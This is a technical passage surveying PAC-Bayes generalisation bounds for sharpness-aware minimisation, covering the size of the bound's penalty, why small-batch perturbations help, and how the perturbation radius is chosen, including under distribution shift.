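For the worst-case loss, a counting argument removes the condition. Suppose the trained weights lie within a distance R of zero, with R fixed in advance. Divide this region into cells no more than ρ across, and in each cell pick the point with the highest risk. These points depend on D but not on the training set, so the bound for a list of M models covers all of them at once. The trained weights have risk no higher than the point picked in their cell. That point is within ρ of the trained weights, so its training loss is at most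 the worst training loss in the ball. With R = 50 and ρ = 0.05, a standard estimate of the number of cells gives a penalty of about 55. This is vacuous, but it is smaller than the theorem's penalty and requires no assumption about noise.

### How large the penalty is

For the same network, with 50,000 examples, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the square root in the theorem has these values:

| Length of the weight vector | Penalty |
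|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 0.002 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 66 |
| 50 | 100 |

The penalty is below 1 only if ‖w‖ is less than about 0.002. The length of 50 is illustrative, not measured, but its exact value matters little because it enters the penalty through a logarithm. Doubling it to 100 raises the penalty only to about 105.

The bound is trivially true when ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1), and after establishing this, the rest of the appendix proof covers only shorter weight vectors. For this network the cut-off is a length of about 0.0037. Every trained WideResNet has a weight vector longer than that, so the bound is trivially true for all of them.

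The obvious repairs do not help much. Centring the prior on the initial weights would replace ‖w‖ with the distance moved in training, but that distance would also have to stay below 0.002. Alternatively, the radius would have to grow to about 1,350, which is 27 times the length of the weight vector. The ball would then contain the all-zero network, which can do no better than guess. With the radius at 0.05 and the length at 50, bringing the penalty down to 1 would take about 500 million training examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 50 billion.

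The noise has to fit inside a ball of radius 0.05, so the prior is about 1,000 times as wide as the posterior in every direction. Each of the 36.5 million weights adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL divergence, for a total of about 250 million. Dziugaite and Roy allowed much more noise, and the KL divergence for their best network was only 5,144.

### From the theorem to the training method

Even a much tighter bound would not apply directly to SAM as people run it, because the algorithm departs from the theorem in several ways.

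One gradient step may fall well short of the true maximum. Foret and colleagues found that, near the end of training on CIFAR-10, five steps raised training error about 13 times as much as one step did (2.26 against 0.17). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared one step with 100 and found differences of up to a factor of ten. Putting the one-step loss into the theorem therefore no longer gives a guaranteed upper limit. *Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) calls this a fundamental limitation of the PAC-Bayes analysis.

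SAM also computes a separate perturbation for each batch, while the theorem uses one perturbation for the whole training set. Suppose increasing one weight raises the loss on batch A by 0.1 and lowers it on batch B by 0.1, and decreasing the weight does the reverse. The loss on the whole set never changes, so its worst-case rise is zero, but the average of the two batches' worst-case rises is 0.1. Researchers call this average, taken over subsets of m examples, m-sharpness. It is never smaller than the sharpness of the whole set, so a bound that uses it still holds but is looser.

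The weight decay term λ‖w‖² is very different from the penalty it replaces. Doubling ‖w‖ from 50 to 100 quadruples λ‖w‖² but raises the theorem's penalty by only 5 per cent. Foret and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the exact penalty depends heavily on details of the proof. Because λ‖w‖² does not depend on ρ, the training objective is always lowest at ρ = 0 and cannot be used to choose a radius. The theorem's bound is no better for this purpose, because at these values of ‖w‖ its penalty falls by about 5 each time ρ doubles, while the perturbed loss can rise by at most 1, so a larger radius would always give a lower bound. In practice people tune ρ on held-out data.

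Finally, SAM minimises cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover. Luo and colleagues say the original bound holds only for 0–1 loss (classification error), though the proof seems to work for any loss between 0 and 1.

### Does the bound explain why SAM works?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it does not. They compared four ways of training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: no perturbation, random perturbations, worst-case perturbations for the whole training set, and worst-case perturbations for batches of 128. Random and whole-set perturbations barely helped. Only the small-batch perturbations improved the test error substantially.

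The theorem's proof is about random noise. Replacing that noise with the worst-case perturbation for the whole training set loosens the bound, and using the worst case for each small batch loosens it again. If a tighter bound meant better performance, random noise should do best and small-batch SAM worst, but the reverse happened. A lower m-sharpness did not guarantee better performance either. On CIFAR-10, SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter solution than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80 per cent compared with 6.17 per cent.

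The ranking argument proves slightly less than it seems to, because a looser upper bound on error does not predict higher error. A PAC-Bayes bound also holds however the weights were found, so one could evaluate the tighter bound for random noise on the weights from small-batch SAM, and the theorem does not imply that the result would be worse than for the other three networks.

But the main conclusion still holds, because the penalty is too large for the bound to explain SAM's improvement. On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the WideResNet's test error from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent. At a penalty of 100, changing the length of the weight vector by about 0.1 per cent moves the bound by as much as this whole improvement. *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) makes a milder criticism, that the bound suggests SAM should perform well but does not completely explain its advantage over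 ordinary training.

### A partial reply

The best defence of the theorem is that SAM may reduce the quantity in the proof after all. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, separate three measures of sharpness: the rise in loss in the worst direction, in the direction of the gradient, and in an average direction. SAM sets out to reduce the worst-direction measure and uses the gradient direction as an approximation, while the generalisation bound depends on the average. Among solutions with minimal training loss, and for a very small radius, these measures favour different ones:

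| Measure of sharpness | What its minimisation favours |
|---|---|
| Worst direction | A small largest curvature |
| Gradient direction | A small smallest non-zero curvature |
| Average direction | A small sum of curvatures |

Wen and colleagues prove that SAM using the whole training set reduces the largest curvature, and that SAM with a batch size of 1 reduces the sum of the curvatures. The second result is surprising because nothing in the algorithm refers to an average direction. They explain it with a toy problem in which each of two training examples has curvature in only one direction, and the two directions differ. For each example, the largest curvature therefore equals the sum, so penalising it one example at a time penalises the total over both.

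Small-batch SAM may be closer to the PAC-Bayes argument than its objective suggests. The supporting proofs need a very small radius and learning rate, and solutions that together form a smooth surface. They also rely on the gradient lining up with the direction of greatest curvature late in training, which need not happen for batches of intermediate size. Luo and colleagues measured this alignment in real networks and found that it was often poor. They got better results by adding the direction of greatest curvature to the perturbation.

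### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, offer what seems the most convincing account of why small batches matter. They approximate training by a continuous random process. For a simplified SAM that moves uphill by ρ times the gradient, without dividing by the gradient's length, the process on average descends

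L_S(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖∇L_S(w)‖² + (ρ/2m) · tr V(w)

Here ∇L_S(w) is the gradient on the whole training set, m is the number of examples used to compute each perturbation, and tr V measures how much the gradient varies between examples. Cutting m from 256 to 64 makes the last term four times as large. If the perturbation uses the whole training set, the last term disappears, and the middle term shrinks near a minimum, where the gradient goes to zero. This matches the experiments in which only small batches helped. The formula for standard SAM is more complicated, but the pattern is similar.

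Near a minimum of cross-entropy loss, tr V is approximately the sum of the curvatures, which also governs the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise. Random noise may still not work as well as SAM because it is much weaker. Random noise of length 0.05 in the WideResNet adds about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times the sum of the curvatures to the loss. With m = 128 and ρ = 0.3, a value that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found to work for the simplified version, SAM adds about 0.001 times the sum, tens of millions of times more. The failure of random noise of the same length is therefore weak evidence against average-case sharpness.

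Andriushchenko and Flammarion got a clear improvement even when they switched from ordinary training to SAM for only about the last tenth of training. This timing also fits the explanation, because the gradient on the whole training set is small late in training, so the disagreement term should dominate.

Their own explanation concerns which solution SAM picks when many fit the training data perfectly. They study a simple regression network in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. When the weights start small, gradient descent finds sparse solutions, with few non-zero coefficients, and these predict well if the true coefficients are also sparse. SAM behaves as if the starting weights had been smaller, by a factor that depends on ρ times the training loss accumulated over time. If that product is 1, perturbing each example separately shrinks the effective starting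 scale to about 37 per cent of the original. With 100 examples, using one perturbation for the whole set shrinks it only to about 99 per cent.

It is unclear how far this carries over to classification. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) analyses a similar two-layer network trained with logistic loss. If SAM brings the loss to zero, it reaches the same kind of solution as gradient descent, but on the way it can rely on minor features of the data first and major ones later. With one training example whose features are 1 and 2, some SAM runs favoured the weaker feature and others shrank towards zero, while gradient descent moved towards the stronger feature from every starting point. An analysis of the limiting solution alone would miss this difference, which can matter in practice because real training always stops after a finite time.

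Chen and Zhou (2026) defend the worst-case view in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They argue that the gradient at the uphill point is useful at w because it points more nearly from w towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at w does. In the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 1, SAM's gradient had turned towards the steep direction. They prove a version of their claim for quadratic losses at large enough distances.

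This may also explain why Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no noticeable gain from ten uphill steps, even though finding a better maximum should help if SAM works by lowering the worst-case loss. According to Chen and Zhou, more steps may reach a higher point, but the path curves, so the gradient at its end may poorly approximate the direction from w to that point. Their method, XSAM, estimates that direction by testing losses in a plane. It outperformed SAM across their experiments, and raised the training time of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 only from 2.40 to 2.43 hours. XSAM has an additional radius to set, which might account for some of the gain.

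Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, say that PAC-Bayes bounds give practitioners little quantitative guidance and derive a formula that does. They ask at which minima SAM can remain without drifting away, and find that the largest curvature must satisfy

λ₁ ≤ ∛( bΓ / (2ρη²) )

where b is the batch size, η the learning rate and Γ a limit on the average length of the gradient. Doubling ρ lowers this limit by about 21 per cent, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by about 37 per cent. The derivation assumes squared loss and a network that is nearly linear close to the minimum. In 900 models trained on CIFAR-100, a larger radius did go with a smaller largest curvature, but test accuracy could fall when the radius was too large. The formula explains why SAM finds flat solutions, and leaves open why those solutions should predict well.

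*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measures the volume of the low-loss region around a solution. SAM found solutions with larger volumes and modestly better test accuracy. The paper concludes that this benefit is fundamentally different from the improvement that comes from more training data.

Any guarantee that SAM generalises well has to assume something about the data or the network. *Flat Minima and Generalization* constructs convex problems, normally the easy case, in which SAM minimises the training loss but may end at a sharp minimum, with a risk that does not shrink as the training set grows. Following the gradient of the exact worst-case loss instead leads to a flat minimum, but the risk can be just as high.

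Sun and Lin (2026) use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained weights change when one training example changes, in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*. They study wide networks with one hidden layer that can fit the data without moving far from their initial weights. After T steps of SAM on all n training examples, the average generalisation gap is at most of order g²/n + 1/T, where g is the distance the weights need to move to reach a training loss of about 1/T. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, which removes the main defect of the PAC-Bayes penalty.

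The result holds only for a radius of at most 1/(ηT²). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50,000 steps, that is 4 × 10⁻⁹, more than ten million times smaller than the usual 0.05. The result also holds at a radius of zero, where SAM is ordinary gradient descent, so it does not show that SAM does any better.

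## Choosing the radius when training and test data share a distribution

The radius that people use for SAM is far larger than the one Sun and Lin's guarantee allows. Neither is a mistake, because "the right radius" can mean three different things:

- The tightest radius gives the lowest limit on the risk of a given trained network.
- The tolerated radius is the largest perturbation that keeps the rise in training loss below a chosen threshold.
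- The best training radius is the setting of SAM, or of training with random noise, that produces the network with the lowest test error.

All three assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A radius meant to cover a change of distribution is a different quantity.

We calculate the tightest and tolerated radii for a network that is already trained. Changing them changes the bound's value, but not the weights at the centre of the noise or their test error. The training radius affects which weights training finds, so a poor choice can reduce test accuracy.

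For Gaussian noise and a quadratic training loss, the tightest and tolerated radii have simple formulas. Let d be the distance that training moved the weights, t the threshold, and "trace" the sum of the curvatures:

tightest: σ² = d / √(λ · trace)

tolerated: σ² = 2t / trace

In the running example (d = 2, λ = 20,000, a trace of 50), the noise scale σ that gives the tightest bound is about 0.045, and the σ tolerated at a threshold of 0.1 is about 0.063. The two are close here, but they depend on different quantities. If training had moved the weights twice as far, the σ² that gives the tightest bound would double. With a thousand times as many examples, and λ reset to match, the σ that gives the tightest bound would fall by a factor of about three, because a large KL divergence adds less to the bound when there are more data. Neither change would affect the tolerated σ.

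No such formula exists for the best training radius, because both calculations start from weights that training has already found.

### A poor radius loosens the bound

Nothing in the PAC-Bayes proof requires σ to be a good choice. If the user fixes it in advance, the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the noisy network holds for every σ. A poor choice gives a higher limit that is still true. (A bound on the unperturbed weights may also need the condition that noise of that size does not lower the risk.)

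We can work out how much a poor choice costs. The two terms of the bound that contain σ are

(trace/2) · σ² + d² / (2λσ²)

One is proportional to σ² and the other to 1/σ², so their sum is smallest when they are equal. If the noise variance σ² is c times its best value, one term is multiplied by c and the other by 1/c. The sum is therefore multiplied by

(c + 1/c) / 2

In the running example, both terms are 0.05 at the best σ, and the remaining term, λ/(8n), adds another 0.05, so the bound on the risk is 0.15 above the training loss. If σ is wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, c is 9 or 1/9, and the sum of the first two terms grows from 0.10 to about 0.46. The bound is then about 0.51 above the training loss.

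| Noise scale σ, relative to the best | Excess with λ = 20,000 | Excess with λ reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 5.01 |

The last column shows how much choosing the best λ for the σ in use recovers, leaving out the small penalty for searching a preset list. Resetting λ helps when the noise is too small. At a third of the best σ, the KL divergence is 9,000 instead of 1,000, and a λ of about 60,000 reduces its effect. When the noise is too large, nearly all the excess comes from the rise in training loss, which λ does not affect. Too little noise is therefore safer than too much in this example.

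The bound is vacuous when the radius is 10 times too large or too small. The quadratic formula overstates the harm of very large noise, since it predicts a rise of 5 in a loss that can only range from 0 to 1. In practice the noisy network would do no better than guessing, and the bound would be roughly the error rate of guessing.

Small errors in σ have little effect. A 10 per cent error raises the excess only from 0.150 to 0.152. If a preset list doubles σ at each step, the nearest value is within a factor of √2 of the best one, and the excess is at most about 0.175. Searching such a list only slightly lowers the probability with which the bound is guaranteed to hold, so the user doesn't need an accurate guess of σ in advance.

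The bound does become false if someone computes the perturbed training loss with a small σ and the KL divergence with a large one, because both terms must use the same σ. In the example, using a third of the best σ for the loss and three times the best σ for the divergence would give an excess of about 0.06, which no theorem supports. For a network that has memorised random labels, using a tiny σ for the loss and a huge σ for the divergence would give a supposed upper limit of about 0.05 on the error, when the actual error is one half.

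### Setting the noise by the rise in training loss

The tolerated radius is the easiest of the three to measure. One draws noise at some σ, measures the average training loss, and adjusts σ until the loss rises by the threshold. According to *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), most existing implementations of PAC-Bayes measures find σ this way. The threshold in that paper was a rise of ½ in the loss of its machine translation models, while Jiang and colleagues let the training error of their image classifiers reach 10 per cent under noise.

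How tight a bound this gives depends on the threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 0.05 gives exactly the σ that makes the bound tightest, because the two σ-dependent terms are then equal. A threshold of 0.1 raises the excess from 0.15 to 0.175, and thresholds of 0.5 or 0.005 both raise it to about 0.56. The best threshold depends on how far the weights have moved, and would be 0.1 if they had moved twice as far.

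The rule is better suited to comparing networks. Jiang and colleagues used 1/σ² alone as one measure of sharpness. For a quadratic loss this equals trace/(2t), so changing the threshold t rescales every network's score by the same factor without changing the ranking. The ranking can change only if the noise reaches regions where the loss is no longer quadratic. A second measure also includes the distance, through the term ‖w − w0‖²/(4σ²).

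For the measures in which noise grows with each weight's size, Jiang and colleagues added a small constant so that zero weights still receive some noise.

### Fitting the noise to the curvature

A single σ treats all weights alike, although some affect the loss far more than others. Wang, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks*, derived a separate best noise scale for each weight. They expanded the training loss around the trained weights, inserted the expansion into a PAC-Bayes bound and minimised the result. For nearly Gaussian noise and a prior with variance v, the answer is roughly

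σᵢ² = 1 / ( λHᵢ + 1/v )

where Hᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in the direction of weight i. The full formula also includes a term for how fast the curvature changes, and a cap that keeps the noise inside the region where the expansion is valid. It assumes that the loss is convex in that region.

With λ = 20,000 and v = 1, a weight with curvature 1 gets a noise scale of about 0.007, and a weight with curvature 100 gets a tenth of that. A weight with no curvature keeps the prior's noise scale of 1.

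These scales depend on the training data, which is allowed because they belong only to the posterior. The prior stays fixed and is much wider, so each weight that must be kept precise adds to the KL divergence, by about 4.5 at curvature 1. With 50,000 examples, 100,000 such weights raise the square-root penalty above 2, so choosing the best noise for every weight does not guarantee a useful bound.

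The formula does solve a problem with fixed radii. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any prediction. A fixed σ that was well chosen before is now too small for the first layer and too large for the second, where the noise is ten times larger relative to the weights. Curvature-based noise instead grows tenfold in the first layer and shrinks tenfold in the second, in step with the weights. Wang, Keskar and colleagues point out that their bound then changes little, because the weights and curvatures enter it only through logarithms.

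The paper took several shortcuts to train networks with this noise, and described this part of the work as heuristic. It estimated curvature from squared gradients, as the Adam optimiser does, and tuned λ on validation data, using 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 100 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a real bound, λ = 0.01 would multiply the KL divergence by 100 instead of dividing it by thousands. The theory was thus used to set which weights received more noise, while the overall amount of noise was tuned on validation data. On all three datasets, the noise tended to lower training accuracy and raise test accuracy.

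Dziugaite and Roy had already found a separate σ for each weight by minimising the bound numerically. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) points out that this noise is independent across weights, while the directions of high curvature usually involve many weights. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 when two weights increase together and none when one rises as the other falls. Independent noise has to be small on both weights, but noise aligned with the curvature can be large in the flat direction, which lowers the KL divergence without raising the training loss. The paper approximates these directions layer by layer and obtains tighter bounds.

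### How sensitive SAM is to its radius

In training, a factor of two in the radius can matter much more than it does in the bound. The clearest example comes from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, where Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing a share of the training labels. They used a two-stage version of SAM, which trains a network and then retrains from scratch on that network's predictions. The validation images kept their correct labels. The results, in per cent, were:

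| Labels changed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| 40% | 31.2 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 40.9 |
| 60% | 52.3 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 | 80.1 |
| 80% | 73.5 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 21.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 89.9 |

The published caption labels these figures validation accuracy, but they must be error rates. They rise with the amount of label noise, and elsewhere the paper reports 91.8 per cent test accuracy for the same method at 60 per cent noise, which is consistent with the 8.7 per cent here being an error rate.

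With 60 per cent of the labels changed, doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced the error from 47.1 to 8.7 per cent. At 0.5 the error was 80.1 per cent, far worse than without SAM. The best radius depends on the data, and with 80 per cent of the labels changed it was 0.05, while 0.1 gave an error of 56.1 per cent. A radius that is too small probably lets the network memorise the wrong labels. One that is too large stops it from learning much, and at 80 per cent noise and ρ = 0.5 the error was 89.9 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

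The radius matters far less with clean labels. Foret and colleagues used grid search to select radii ranging from 0.01 for house-number images to 0.2 for one network on CIFAR-100, but using 0.05 everywhere preserved much of the benefit. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained network to recognise car models, the error was 5.94 per cent without SAM, 5.57 per cent at the default radius and 5.18 per cent at the tuned one. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, tuning did not change the reported error.

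*Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, a 2026 paper on a SAM variant called GEAR-SAM, also reports that accuracy varies little with the radius. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 81.45 per cent accuracy at ρ = 0.10, 81.83 at 0.20 and 81.22 at 0.30. This 0.61-point range is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs of similar networks, so the peak at 0.20 is not well established.

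### Training noise and test noise

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, tested whether the best amount of weight noise for training matches the amount the network will face in use. They did so because low-power analogue chips store weights imprecisely, so networks deployed on them have noisy weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with random weight noise of various sizes, scaled to the largest weight in each filter, and measured test accuracy under noise of other sizes.

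| Noise at test time | Accuracy with the same noise in training | Best training noise | Accuracy with the best training noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 0 | 79.31% |
| 0.02 | 77.64% | 0.05 | 77.65% |
| 0.03 | 75.82% | 0.05 | 76.26% |
| 0.05 | 70.43% | 0.06 | 71.04% |
| 0.07 | 59.39% | 0.08 | 61.36% |

In every row with test noise, the best training noise was larger than the test noise. The advantage of the larger noise was negligible in the second row and about two percentage points in the last, where accuracy also varied by nearly three points between noise samples. The pattern across rows is more convincing than any single comparison.

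Jacobson and colleagues explain it with a PAC-Bayes bound. If more noise raises the risk, a bound on the risk at a larger noise scale also bounds the risk at a smaller one. The bound for the larger scale has a smaller KL divergence, so it can be tighter even though the perturbed training loss is higher. This fits the rows with test noise, but the same argument applies when the test noise is zero, where training without noise was best. The theorem allows larger noise to give a tighter bound but does not imply that training with that noise gives a better network.

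They also found that the network with the lowest perturbed training loss need not have the best test accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, training with noise of 0.08 gave both the highest perturbed training loss and the best test accuracy at every noise level they measured.

For SAM, the best constant radius stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 regardless of the test noise. At a radius of 0.8, accuracy without test noise fell to 72.34 per cent, compared with 81.15 at 0.2 and 79.31 for ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues explain that a large perturbation quickly drives the weights into a flat region where the gradients are tiny, so training stalls before it reaches a low loss.

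When the radius instead started at zero and increased gradually, its best final value rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and accuracy at the highest test noise improved from 53.61 to 60.24 per cent. The best training radius therefore depends on when it is applied during training, as well as on the network and data.

### A larger radius and flatter solutions

SAM minimises the perturbed training loss, which is the training loss plus the amount it rises when the weights are perturbed. A sharp solution can therefore have a low perturbed loss if its training loss is low enough. This means that increasing ρ, which is usually done to find a flatter solution, may not produce one.

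Suppose solution A has zero training loss and a largest curvature of 24, while solution B has a training loss of 0.029 and a largest curvature of 1. At ρ = 0.05 the perturbed losses are 0.0300 for A and 0.0303 for B, so the objective slightly favours the sharp solution. At ρ = 0.1 they are 0.120 and 0.034, so it strongly favours the flat one. The radius determines how much extra training loss SAM trades for flatness. A 2022 variant called GSAM addresses this by also minimising the "surrogate gap", the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed losses.

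Deng and Pang found that a larger radius was associated with a lower maximum curvature in all 50 of their combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate. The association was statistically significant in 49 of them.

Their results on accuracy are harder to reconcile with the theory. They pooled all the models of each architecture and compared test accuracy with the part of their curvature limit that depends on batch size, learning rate and radius. The rank correlation was about +0.9 for both architectures, so accuracy tended to be higher where the limit allowed sharper solutions. They treat this as a strong association but don't discuss its direction. Since the pooled models also differ in learning rate, which affects the limit more strongly than the radius does, the result is weak evidence about the radius itself and doesn't show that a larger radius is better.

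*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds the opposite link between radius and flatness, with a larger ρ leading to sharper final solutions, often with a smaller generalisation gap. The sharpest solution, at ρ = 0.50, was not the best. In one setting, a very small radius of 0.0025 produced a network that was flatter and performed better than one trained ordinarily, but larger radii generally did better still. Deng and Pang's theorem describes small movements around a solution that fits the training data perfectly, so it need not hold for a whole training run. A user who wants a flat solution should measure its curvature rather than infer it from ρ.

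### Width and layers

Any recommended radius also depends on the size of the network. In a layer with h inputs and h outputs, random noise of total length ρ changes each of the h² weights by about ρ/h. Each output adds up h of these changes, which partly cancel, so it moves by about ρ/√h times the typical input. Widening the layer from 600 to 2,400 units therefore halves the effect of a fixed ρ.

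If σ is fixed instead, each output moves by about σ√h times the typical input, so the same widening doubles the effect. Keeping the effect constant would require doubling ρ or halving σ. This calculation applies to random noise. SAM's perturbation follows the gradient, so its changes to the weights do not cancel in the same way, and the best ρ for SAM may follow a different rule.

SAM also divides its radius unevenly between layers. As the GEAR-SAM paper points out, each block of weights gets a share proportional to the length of its gradient on the current batch. In a two-layer network with gradients of length 3 and 4, a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.06 in the first layer and 0.08 in the second. These shares can change with every batch and do not directly account for curvature. GEAR-SAM keeps the total radius fixed but sets the shares using a running average of squared gradients.

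### Learning the radius during training

A grid search over six radii takes six training runs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead adjust ρ during a single run, using a method called LETS from *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius*. After each SAM update, LETS measures the loss on a training batch and a validation batch, then changes ρ in the direction that should reduce the squared difference between the two losses. The exact calculation needs second derivatives, which LETS approximates with squared gradients.

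Accuracy improved modestly on every image task:

| Task and network | Ordinary training | SAM | SAM with LETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.41% | 96.52% | 96.81% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.17% | 80.17% | 80.71% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 81.56% | 83.42% | 84.78% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.11% | 77.47% | 77.67% |

It is less clear why LETS works. In these experiments the "validation" batches came from the training set. The expected difference in loss between two random batches from the same set is zero whatever the radius, so the squared difference measures how much the loss varies between batches, not how well the network generalises. The choice of objective also had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 80.54 per cent when minimising the validation loss, 80.62 per cent with the difference and 80.71 per cent with the squared difference. Using held-out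 examples would bring LETS closer to its stated purpose.

The starting radius also had little effect on accuracy when Wang, Jiang and colleagues combined LETS with ASAM, a variant of SAM that scales the perturbation to the size of the weights. With starting values from 0.01 to 2, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 81.36 and 81.75 per cent. Either the learned radius ended up in a similar place each time or accuracy on this task depends little on the radius, and we can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

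Other methods adjust the radius using only the training loss. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) chooses a permitted rise in loss, s, and sets the radius to s divided by the length of the gradient. With s = 0.01, a gradient of length 0.2 gives a radius of 0.05, and a gradient of length 0.02 gives 0.5. The method therefore sets a tolerated radius at every training step, estimating the rise in loss from the gradient instead of measuring it.

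Deng and Pang propose TLC-SAM, which compares the actual rise in loss with the rise predicted from the slope. The method reduces the radius ρ when the prediction gets worse and increases it when the prediction improves. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the radius started at 0.1 and often reached 0.3 late in training. The largest curvature was 151, compared with 167 for ordinary SAM, and accuracy was 81.61 per cent, compared with 81.08. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.01 to +0.53 percentage points.

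These proposals disagree on where the radius should be large. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that a fixed ρ may be too small to escape a very sharp region and unnecessarily large in a flat one. TLC-SAM tends to do the reverse, because high curvature worsens the slope's prediction and so reduces the radius.

Results also conflict on how the radius should change during training. Jacobson and colleagues got better results by increasing ρ as training went on. But *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) shows that a constant radius limits how small the gradient is guaranteed to become. For standard SAM, the guarantee stops at a floor of Lρ, where L is an upper limit on the curvature. With L = 24 and ρ = 0.05 the floor is 1.2, and it rises in proportion to the radius. The theorem doesn't rule out increasing the radius, because actual training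 may get well below the floor and a smaller training gradient need not mean a lower test error. Until these conflicts are resolved, a small grid search on held-out data seems the safer choice wherever there is enough compute for the extra training runs.

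## When the test data come from a different distribution

A grid search on held-out data finds a good radius for data from the same distribution. If someone trains a classifier on photographs from one camera and uses it on photographs from another, the best radius and the error rate may both change.

The PAC-Bayes guarantee bounds L_D(w), the expected loss on the distribution D that produced the training set, so it does not extend to the second camera. Let T be the distribution of the test data and L_T(w) the expected loss on it. The proof starts from the fact that L_D(w) − L_S(w) averages to zero over training sets. For the second camera, the gap is L_T(w) − L_S(w), which averages to L_T(w) − L_D(w). If the error is ten percentage points higher on T than on D and λ is 20,000, the average exponential in the proof is larger by a factor of exp(2,000). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ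 adds 0.1 to the bound. This term does not depend on n, so more training data from the first camera do not reduce it.

Some researchers argue that flatness helps even under distribution shift, because a small change in the data acts like a small change in the weights. If so, a large enough perturbation radius should account for the shift.

### How a shift becomes a change of weights

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *GA-SAM*, set out this argument in detail. Let w_D be the weights with the lowest loss on the training distribution and w_T those with the lowest loss on the test distribution. The displacement is Δ = w_T − w_D. Near the two minima, they argue, the loss surfaces have almost the same shape:

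L_T(w) ≈ L_D(w − Δ) + c, where c = L_T(w_T) − L_D(w_D)

The loss of w_D on the test distribution is therefore about the same as the loss of the perturbed weights w_D − Δ on the training distribution, apart from the constant c.

The size of Δ depends on how much more common each example is in the test data:

r(z) = p_T(z)/p_D(z) − 1

Here p_T and p_D are the densities of the two distributions. An example that is twice as common in the test data has r = 1, and one that is half as common has r = −0.5. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, of the training loss at w_D, then

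Δ ≈ −H⁻¹ · E_D[ r(z) ∇ℓ(w_D, z) ]

At w_D the per-example gradients average to zero. The test distribution reweights the examples by r, so the gradients no longer cancel and their average becomes E_D[r∇ℓ]. Moving the parameters by Δ changes this average by about HΔ, so the new minimum is approximately where E_D[r∇ℓ] + HΔ = 0.

If every curvature in the region is at least μ, a condition known as strong convexity, the length of the displacement is at most about

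‖Δ‖ ≤ (1/μ) · √( E_D[r²] · E_D[‖∇ℓ‖²] )

For a small shift, E_D[r²] is about twice the KL divergence of T from D. The limit on the length of the displacement is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence.

### Which steps are approximations

The formula for Δ comes from a first-order expansion of the gradient. It also drops the product of r and the change in each example's gradient, assuming both are small. The claim that the two surfaces have the same shape also requires their curvatures to differ by much less than μ.

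Neural networks fit this last condition badly because they usually have many directions with almost no curvature, so μ is close to zero, the Hessian has no usable inverse, and the limit on ‖Δ‖ is very large. The ratio r also has no finite value for examples that the training distribution never produces, such as sketches when all the training images are photographs. Strictly, the theory covers only mild reweighting of examples that the training distribution already produces.

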